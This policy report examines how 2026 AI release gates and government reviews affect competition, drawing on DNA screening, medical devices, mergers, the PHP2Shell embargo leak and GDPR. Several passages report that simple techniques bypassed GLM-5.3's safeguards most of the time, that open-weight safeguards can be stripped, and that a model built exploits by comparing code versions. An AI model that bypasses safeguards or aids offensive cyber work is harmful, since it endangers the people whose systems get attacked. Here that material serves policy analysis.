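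In other tests, GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Anthropic's best model, Mythos 5, in finding flaws but not in exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding flaws, just above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On a test of exploiting them, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The security research firm Irregular set GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so trailing it does not settle whether GLM-5.3 is Mythos-class.

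Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence for the forecast because AISI, which sells no models, found it on par with Mythos 5. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data, yet the model still reached that level.

Anthropic was also right about safeguards. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove most of this protection, as with other open-weight models.

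Anthropic's forecast runs until June 2027 and looks sound so far, although three companies may not be "many". *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went further in June, prematurely arguing that open-weight models had already closed the gap. AISI's results the next month put the best open-weight model level with closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, all older than Mythos Preview. Glasswing's first partners had almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 were due, and almost seven before those of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

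### What the delays cost in sales

The commercial cost of the delays is much harder to measure. The US export controls kept Fable offline from 12 June until the end of the month, so the whole outage fell in the second quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter results could reflect customers who left in June and stayed away, but new customers, new models and the price of computing would also affect those results, so the accounts alone can't show how much the outage cost.

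Usage figures have a similar problem. Taboga estimated usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its traffic in one week of January 2026 and 23% in the week that began on 20 July, less than three weeks after Fable returned. But those figures are six months apart, and traffic to these closed models nearly tripled in that time even though their share fell. OpenRouter's users can also switch models far more easily than most companies can. They could have moved to cheaper models even without a gate.

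The government's two interventions partly offset each other. OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, when Anthropic's customers had been without Fable for two weeks. A launch that day might have won over many of them, but officials asked OpenAI to wait. By the time they approved a broad launch, Fable had been back for a week.

The wait also shortened OpenAI's time on the market before its next competitor launched. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July at roughly half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the new model tied with Sol in one public ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). OpenAI's plan would have given it 20 days on the market before then, but the approval reported on 8 July left it about eight. Nobody can tell from these dates how many sales OpenAI lost.

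#### Share prices after a rival's launch

Taboga compared how financial markets moved when two strong Chinese models appeared, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
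| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |

DeepSeek reported very low training costs, which made investors doubt how many chips the industry would need, so NVIDIA's shares fell the most. Moonshot, by contrast, priced Kimi K3 much closer to leading models. Taboga's interpretation is that investors saw Kimi K3 as another credible competitor, which hurt other Chinese developers that sold similar models and little else.

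American developers have more ways to keep their customers. They sell finished products, such as coding assistants, that customers have already connected to their own systems, and they offer contracts and support. They also have the computing capacity to serve many people, whereas Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions for a time because demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its capacity. A customer who loses access for a few weeks may therefore wait, though some do switch. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

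A short gate seems to hurt a large developer less than one would expect from the weeks of leadership it loses. A sudden withdrawal may hurt more than a planned gate of the same length, because customers in banking or healthcare pay partly for reliable service.

The study covers the launches of rival models, so it measures neither effect, and none of the falls in the table is a cost of gating. Taboga also declines to attribute the falls to the launches alone. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chip makers and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can distort prices.

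### Partners and the firms left out

By June, many of Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release, as well as to find flaws. The partners also shared methods with one another and had outside help sorting the model's findings. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms suggests that early access reduced attacks on partners' products. A software maker with access could therefore sell a safer product than a competitor without it.

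Anthropic favoured large firms by choosing partners whose software many others rely on. That is a sensible way to limit access to a dangerous tool, but a small company that competes with a partner will rarely qualify, because few people depend on its software yet.

Firms outside Glasswing had alternatives. OpenAI opened its own programme to thousands of individuals within a week of Anthropic's announcement. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. Open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI calculated that tasks both models solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. The substitutes were weaker at building exploits than at finding flaws, so outsiders were at a greater disadvantage in building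 exploits, which matters most to firms that sell simulated attacks.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent registration that Anthropic and OpenAI require for their most capable cyber models. Restricting access to a model lets competitors market to the people excluded, even when their own model is weaker.

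#### Allied countries

Foreign organisations could lose access even after Anthropic had admitted them. The June export controls cut everyone off, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. A British hospital or a German power company needed protection as much as an American one, but its access depended on a decision by the US government.

In the same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict such capabilities to benign users. If so, keeping allied defenders waiting did clear harm for a doubtful benefit.

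Allied customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models instead. Taboga points out that Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, which deters many customers from using a Chinese company's hosted service. This concern applies much less to an organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own computers, because it sends no data back to the developer. American restrictions may therefore push allied customers towards the Chinese developers that the restrictions were meant to keep behind, though the OpenRouter figures can't show whether this has happened.

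### Newcomers and the unpublished framework

In September a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by the advocacy groups ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models before release. The administration had shown the framework to selected technology companies in August. Stan, citing Semafor, reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally not included in those conversations. The coalition argued that keeping the framework secret entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what it says.

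The framework probably does little immediate harm to most open-source companies, because it reportedly exempts open-weight models. But these companies have to rely on press reports about the exemption, and officials could narrow it without telling them.

A small American company that hosts its own model is more exposed. Executive Order 14409 covers models according to their cyber capability and has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with an unusually capable model could face the same review as OpenAI. OpenAI knows what officials want to see and can prepare it during training, while the start-up might learn this only when it is ready to launch. The start-up may also have just one product, so a month's delay would hold up its whole business, whereas Google would still have income from search and advertising.

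The number of such companies is unclear, since training a model of this kind usually takes enormous sums. The letter is also weak evidence that any newcomer has lost business, because advocacy groups led it. ARI wants developers to prove that their models are safe, so it was not asking for lighter rules. That makes its complaint about secrecy more credible, since publishing the framework would help small companies without weakening the review.

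### Do leading developers want rules to hold off competitors?

After Kimi K3's launch, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that American AI developers were "clearly worried". He argued that their chief executives would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they saw these as a serious competitive threat.

Concerns about competition and safety can coexist. Z.ai had strong commercial reasons to publish GLM-5.3 at once, but delayed the weights because of what the model could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in publishing criticism of a competitor's product, but others reached similar conclusions. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. The non-profit SaferAI had found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks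 it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Mozilla also has interests, as a long-standing advocate of open software.

Companies can profit from rules that raise their rivals' costs, so asking whom the rules burden is more useful than asking why a company supports them. Defenders of the state laws can point out that firms with annual revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from most of the duties.

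The reply holds even for some of the leading developers' strongest challengers. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, though investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026. Taboga puts Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June. On those figures, both would fall below California's revenue threshold, so a company that wanted these laws to hold off Chinese open-weight models would have asked for a different test.

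Yet the same thresholds give careful developers a reason to complain. California requires Anthropic to publish a safety framework and can fine the company for breaking it, while Z.ai, whose model had much weaker safeguards in Anthropic's tests, would have only the basic duties.

Leading American developers have not obtained a ban on open weights either. According to Mozilla, the US government debated one during the summer and decided against it.

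The charge is stronger against the White House's framework. The underlying order has no revenue threshold, and only selected companies have read the framework. Its reported exemption helps open-weight challengers, so small American developers of hosted models have the most to fear. Whether or not large developers asked for the secrecy, it gives them an advantage over these smaller companies.

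## What have gates and waiting periods done to competitors in other industries?

The gates and government reviews of 2026 are too recent to show lasting effects on competition between AI developers. Sellers of synthetic DNA, medical devices and web software have worked under comparable rules or customs for years, and so have companies that merge. Economists have measured how some of these rules affected competitors.

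### DNA synthesis

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence. Because the same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus, careful companies screen their orders. They compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, an employee has to investigate before the company ships the order.

No general US law requires this screening. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that adopted common screening rules in 2009, has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Even if that estimate is right, a customer whom every member turns away can still try the companies that hold the other 20%.

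Companies that screen orders complain about the cost, though reliable figures are hard to find. Software compares the sequences cheaply, but an expert has to investigate each flagged order, and the expert's time doesn't get cheaper as DNA does. If screening cost an average of $5 an order (an invented figure), it would take up 1% of the price of a $500 order but 10% of the price of a $50 one. A rival that skipped screening could charge that much less for an identical product.

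In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (US Congress, 2026), which would make screening compulsory. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make companies screen both their orders and their customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to a summary by PolicyRisk, companies would also have to undergo audits and help detect split orders, in which a customer buys fragments of a dangerous sequence from several suppliers. A company that screens alone can't detect a split order because it sees only its own fragment. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. A company would also have to comply to sell to anyone who receives federal funds.

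The bill would cover every company that sells to American customers, including foreign ones, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the bill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, also endorsed it. But the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the American Institute of Physics's tracker lists no action since. A House bill would support voluntary standards instead. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Common standards might make screening cheaper, but companies that don't screen would keep their price advantage.

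Of these cases, DNA synthesis best fits the complaint that careful AI developers lose out, because some companies restrain themselves and others don't. But the complaint rests on reasoning about costs. Measuring how much business the careful companies lose would require sales figures from both kinds of company.

Synthetic DNA and AI models also differ as products. Any competent supplier can make the same DNA sequence, so a company that turns a customer away has no technical lead to win that customer back. An AI developer that gates its best model may have weeks or months before anyone offers an equal. A DNA company also loses control of its product after shipping it, unlike a company that hosts an AI model. But a DNA company turns away very few customers, so its main loss is the cost of checking the rest. Similarly, most users never trigger Fable's classifiers.

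### Medical devices

In the United States, a company must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not just notify it, before selling a high-risk medical device such as a coronary stent. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) tested whether the first company to enter a new category of device waits longer for approval than the companies that follow it.

*What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (OrthoStreams, 2015) reports that pioneers waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer than followers for approval. These figures imply waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. The data cover 847 approvals between 1977 and 2007 in 249 product codes, the FDA's labels for types of device.

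Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage* puts the added cost at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million. The pioneer also loses 16% to 21% of the time it could expect to have before a competitor arrives, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes an earlier version of the research.

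Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new a device's technology was. Many of the long delays involved familiar technology in a new product category, where nobody had yet settled what evidence a device needed. The FDA was unsure how to weigh different kinds of study, and the company was unsure which data to collect.

Stern also looked at nine devices for which the FDA had published formal guidance. Later applicants' approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the guidance came out. Some of that fall may have come from the agency's experience of handling more applications by then. But guidance would explain why drugs show the opposite pattern, with followers waiting slightly longer than pioneers. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* cites Stern's point that drugs are a fairly uniform group of products that have been regulated for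 decades. In an online discussion hosted by IGERT, an American graduate training programme, Stern said that approval therefore lengthens a drug pioneer's time without competition and shortens a device pioneer's.

#### Small and cautious companies

Fierce Biotech reports that private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of devices that were the first of their kind. This fits the idea that a long, uncertain wait is hardest on companies with little money, although small companies may also lack the research budgets to develop a new kind of device.

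*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides stronger evidence by studying occasions when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not for others. Innovation rose in the types with lighter rules, most of all among smaller firms and firms with less experience of regulation. More firms entered, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. Because Rogers could compare affected devices with unaffected ones, a general change in the industry is less likely to explain the result.

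Neither study measures how careful a company was, and a pioneer may be less careful than its followers. *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, addresses this more directly. Some interviewees thought that pharmaceutical companies had stricter processes for acting responsibly than start-ups did, but held back when the rules were unclear. This left more of the field to start-ups, many of which launched products without contacting regulators first. Others had told the head of one start-up to avoid "regulatory-heavy pathways as much as possible". These are opinions from people in the industry, and pharmaceutical companies have other reasons to move slowly, but the interviewees describe the same disadvantage that careful AI developers complain of.

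#### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 also met officials who had no settled test. If the pattern in devices holds, later models should get through faster.

The AI delays were much shorter than the device delays. OpenAI waited 12 days for GPT-5.6, while a device pioneer loses 7.2 months, which is longer than many AI models stay at the top. But the delays may be similar as a share of the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days, and a 12-day delay would use up 19% of a lead that long, which is within Stern's range for devices.

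Medical devices and AI differ more in whether followers must also wait. A company that copies a stent still has to apply to the FDA and wait, so the pioneer loses only the difference between two long waits. A leading AI developer could lose the whole length of its own wait to an exempt open-weight rival.

### Merger notification

American merger law has the kind of waiting period that people often propose for AI. Under the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Act* of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Either agency can extend the wait by asking for more information. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge when the waiting period ends.

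Smaller mergers are exempt because, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), they seldom threaten competition, so exempting them saves money and time at little risk. In 2001, Congress raised the exemption threshold from $15 million to $50 million (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*).

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this jump as an experiment. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares deals that became exempt with deals whose treatment stayed the same. If $E$ is the number of newly exempt deals and $R$ the number in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the exemption is

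$$(E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}).$$

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all mergers, such as a recession. The estimate is sound if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes essentially all of the rise to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny. If so, the old rule had prevented many mergers without an official challenge, because companies that expected questions did not propose them.

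Stapp objects that a count of mergers doesn't show whether customers were worse off. Some mergers between small rivals may save costs without raising prices. Wollmann answered part of this objection in a later study of American dialysis clinics, summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. The government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. Exemption from notification cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%, other things being equal, and exempt purchases that concentrated ownership made care worse. These results come partly from a statistical model of how clinics and officials behave, and one industry may not represent others. But they show that small deals can do harm in small markets, such as when the only two clinics in a town merge.

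#### Staying outside the rule

Companies can also avoid notification by changing the form of a deal. Instead of buying the AI chipmaker Groq, NVIDIA took a non-exclusive licence to its technology and agreed to hire its key staff. The parties apparently did not file a merger notification. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NVIDIA in March 2026 suggesting that this may have broken the law. Under Rule 801.90, officials must ignore devices meant to avoid notification and look at the substance of a deal. The letter is an accusation, and a company can have other reasons to prefer a licence.

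AI developers can avoid rules in similar ways, such as by training with slightly less compute or publishing a model's weights. But using less compute may weaken a model and publishing the weights gives it away, whereas companies can easily make a deal a little smaller. Wollmann's results are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to an exemption that is easy to use than of how many AI developers would change their plans.

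Waiting also affects merging companies and AI developers differently. Merging companies usually need months to arrange the money and contracts, so they can spend much of the 30 days on that work. They are seldom racing a rival to complete the same deal, whereas AI developers often race to launch. But merging companies know from the start how long the first wait lasts and what it means if the regulator doesn't respond, and in June 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew these things.

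A final difference is that officials can ask a court to break up a merger that turns out to be harmful, but they have no way to recall weights that people have downloaded. Breaking up a merger is still slow and difficult.

### Software vulnerability embargoes

When someone finds a serious flaw in widely used software, they usually tell its maintainers in private. The maintainers write a patch and agree on a date to publish it. Until then the flaw is under embargo, which means everyone who knows about it promises to keep it secret. The maintainers often tell selected companies early, such as cloud hosts and firms that package the software for others, so they can test the patch and install it on the day it is published.

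The selected companies and their customers benefit most. A host that has had a week to prepare can protect thousands of websites within minutes of the flaw's publication, while hosts that weren't told early learn of it when attackers do. Project Glasswing gave its partners a similar advantage, but through a tool for finding flaws rather than early notice of a single flaw.

#### The PHP emergency

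In October 2026 an embargo failed on two flaws that researchers had found in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites whose server-side programming language is known. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run their own code on a web server and take it over. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the PHP team planned to publish the details and the patches together at 2 p.m. GMT on 21 October.

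A day before that, someone posted the flaws' secret identifiers on the forum Hacker News. The post, since deleted, said the flaws affected versions as far back as PHP 5 and let attackers run code remotely. It wrongly gave 22 October as the publication date and rated the severity at the maximum of 10, while the PHP team's score was 9.2. The mistakes suggest the poster had heard about the flaws second-hand. The security company WatchTowr then confirmed the identifiers were real.

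Cybersecurity agencies in Britain and the EU told organisations to be ready to patch immediately. The EU's response team, CERT-EU, added that anyone who couldn't should consider taking affected applications off the public internet. The PHP team kept to its date but reserved the right to publish earlier if attacks began.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, three days before the forum post. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October. The post therefore can't have caused the earliest attempts. Somebody may have leaked the flaws privately or found them independently. A researcher may also have been testing them, since sensor data looks much the same whoever makes the attempt.

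Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell multiplied soon after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. The precautions also did damage, as Japanese banks had gone offline. Evidence of actual break-ins emerged six days later. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes 24 compromised firewalls, targets in four countries and a breach of a network linked to the US government. The headline attributes the attacks to hackers linked to China.

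Irei was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), whether the industry had overreacted. There have been few known break-ins, given that most of the world's websites use the software. That could mean the danger was smaller than people feared, or that the rush to patch worked.

#### How secrets get out

The forum post is the simplest kind of leak, in which one person discloses too much. Preparing a fix can also reveal a flaw. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont used PHP's public pre-release builds to work out in advance which versions would contain the patches. Attackers can go further and compare old code with new to find what changed, which is how GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits.

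Fastly's *PHP2Shell* warns that companies can also reveal a flaw that is still under embargo by protecting their customers from it too early. If a company that filters web traffic adds a rule to block an unpublished attack, somebody can study what the filter blocks and work out the flaw. The rule makes the company's customers safer for a few days but puts everyone else at greater risk. A competitor that keeps the embargo leaves its own customers unprotected during that time and may look slow, which is a small penalty for being careful. Fastly competes with other companies that filter traffic, so it has an interest in how people judge such conduct.

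Firms with little preparation fared worst. InfoQ reports that on the day the patches came out, operators were trying to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. The patches covered only PHP 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. Small firms often lack the staff that large hosts have for this work, so they would probably have struggled even if the embargo had held.

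PHP provides evidence about how selective early access breaks down, but little about market shares. The main difference from AI is that a company given early notice of a flaw can reveal it to others in one sentence, which isn't possible with a hosted model. An embargo also ends with a patch, which makes the flaw harmless to everyone who installs it. A capable model has no equivalent fix, so its developer has to maintain safeguards for as long as people can use it.

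### EU data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) put the same duties on large and small companies, and economists could observe how their customers responded. This makes it a useful comparison, even though it has no gate or waiting period. The law required organisations to limit the personal data they process and, in many cases, to get people's consent. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

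*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media buttons. Many of these services process visitors' personal data, so using them added to a website's legal risk. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, appearing as a visitor from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

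Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4. The researchers then measured whether large vendors lost less than small ones, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). If vendor $j$ has a market share of $s_j$ percent, then

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2.$$

The index is 1,000 for ten equal vendors, and 3,000 for one vendor with half the market and five with 10% each. If every vendor loses the same proportion of its customers, the index doesn't change. It rises only if customers favour vendors that were already large.

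| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after a week | HHI before | HHI after a week | Change in HHI by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | 146 | 171 | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 | 436 | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% |

Concentration rose in each of the four largest categories, and by 17% overall. Google and Facebook account for the increase, and concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6%. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

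Large vendors seem to have gained because websites chose them, rather than because people consent more readily to names they recognise. Concentration rose about as much on sites without a consent tool (16.5%) as on sites with one (19.8%). Websites may have thought the large vendors did better work or carried less legal risk.

By December, the number of vendors and the overall concentration had returned to their starting levels. Weak enforcement may be one reason, because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. But websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and that growth may have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites unaffected by the law, so they trust the results from the first week most. Advertising, which regulators criticised most, was still 6% more concentrated at the end of the year.

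Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* and also found higher concentration. Websites with audiences outside the EU also cut ties to vendors, although the law did not bind them. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with few European visitors dropped more vendors than sites with mostly European ones. They suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, even if a site earns very little in Europe. Fines under the EU's AI Act also depend on worldwide turnover, so a developer with few European customers might prefer to leave that market.

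The GDPR study can't distinguish careful vendors from careless ones. A small vendor that handled data carefully may have lost as many customers as a careless one, because websites could not easily tell them apart and had more reason to trust a well-known vendor. A careful AI start-up could have the same problem if its customers come to treat a developer's size as a sign that it follows the rules.

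That risk depends on customers having a reason to worry. Under the GDPR, a website could be fined for what happened to its visitors' data, while the main AI release laws put their duties on the developer. Websites could also easily drop one of 14 vendors, but a company that has built its products around one AI model can't switch so easily. The market for web services was unusually fragmented, with an overall index of 146, whereas only a handful of companies sell leading AI models. Driving out one of them would matter far more than driving out one of 165 advertising vendors.

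### Which penalties the cases support

| Case | Penalty on the careful | Penalty on the small | Activity moves to what is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | Likely, but nobody has shown its size | Unclear | Possible, if customers choose suppliers that don't screen |
| Medical devices | Some, from interviews in digital health | Yes | Some, from the same interviews |
| Merger notification | No evidence | No evidence | Yes |
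| Vulnerability embargoes | Slight, for companies that keep the secret | Likely, for firms told late | No evidence |
| GDPR | The study can't tell | Yes, at least for a time | No evidence |

Merger notification gives the clearest evidence that activity moves to whatever a rule exempts, because Wollmann could compare exempt and non-exempt deals when the threshold changed. The device studies and the GDPR study support the claim that regulation puts small companies at a disadvantage, through long and uncertain approval for devices and through customers' preference for the largest vendors under the GDPR.

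The evidence that careful companies are penalized is weaker. It consists of the costs of DNA screening, opinions in digital health and a vendor's complaint about embargoes. None of the economic studies compared careful companies with careless ones of the same size. Economists can look up a company's revenue or the date of its application, but they have no such record of how careful it was.

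## Which rules would spread the burden more evenly?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026, and the centre-left think tank Third Way published its own in August. All three plans would require outside evaluation of the most capable models, so developers could no longer decline it. They differ most on whether anyone could stop a release.

### Three proposals

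Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At least every six months, each developer would publish a report on the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. At least one independent evaluator would examine the developer's models and publish a review of the report.

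A government agency could act on any of four violations: missing documents, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents this power as one option and would let lawmakers start with lighter measures. The framework sets no waiting period, and a developer could apparently release a new model between reviews.

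OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026; authorship confirmed in Khan, 2026) proposes that the most capable models undergo evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release, once CAISI has enough staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this civilian tester with the executive order's reliance on the NSA.

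Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argued that a model that fails its review should not be released to the public. The rule would apply to any company releasing a frontier model in the United States, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get each model first. Either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government could do the reviews. Sexton noted that the FRONTIER Act relies on such auditors but does not require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

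If a test can't block a release, careful developers still bear much of the burden of restraint. Suppose CAISI finds the same fault in two models. The more careful developer fixes it and launches a month late, while the other launches on time and publicly disputes the finding. OpenAI's plan relies on bad publicity and later lawsuits to punish the second developer. Khan thinks this makes the "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice.

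Six design choices affect how evenly a rule spreads its burden, and the plans handle them differently:

| Design choice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Third Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test capabilities | Independent evaluators | CAISI, plus periodic checks by certified assessors | CAISI or licensed auditors |
| Open-weight and foreign developers | No exemption, but size thresholds may miss some | No exemption; federal agencies avoid unevaluated models | Anyone releasing a frontier model in the US |
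| Fixed deadline, then release by default | No waiting period | Yes | Time limits on decisions, but no stated default |
| Gated period counts towards the wait | No waiting period | Not addressed | Not addressed, but defenders get access first |
| Protection for prompt disclosure | Incident reports stay out of public records | Only for employees who raise concerns | Not addressed |
| Published criteria and appeal | Listed violations and fast court review | Clear thresholds for retesting; no block to appeal | Transparent evaluations; no stated appeal |

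### Tests run by outsiders

Outside tests reduce the advantage of developers that don't look for danger, but the testers need a way to choose models that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of them. OpenAI would have "the most capable" models tested, which could restore that advantage unless the law defines those models by something a developer can't avoid knowing, such as training compute.

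The benefit also depends on how often outside evaluators find real dangers, and they often get too little time and access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators usually have days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

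Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. At the second, they also see some of its internal workings and learn much about how the developer built and tested it. At the third, they can inspect the whole model and retrain it. The third level suits large jumps in capability and cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation's result, so evaluators would need it for a gate like Third Way's.

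Deep access has drawbacks for the developer. A leak could reveal how to defeat its safeguards, and an evaluator that works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Thorough assessments also take time. The longest that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 business days, or about four weeks, which would use up nearly all of the 30 days in Executive Order 14409.

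Testing bodies are also short of staff. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year. Khan expects that even with that much money, it would be hard to hire experts, whom AI companies pay more, and to set up computers cleared for classified work. Most people with the right experience have worked for the companies they would be testing.

Private evaluators have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Khan points out that there are only about five leading developers, so the government could probably test their models itself sooner than it could build an industry of certified assessors. Government testing seems the better way to start, although CAISI's reported informal channel to the White House would worry any developer that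 officials dislike.

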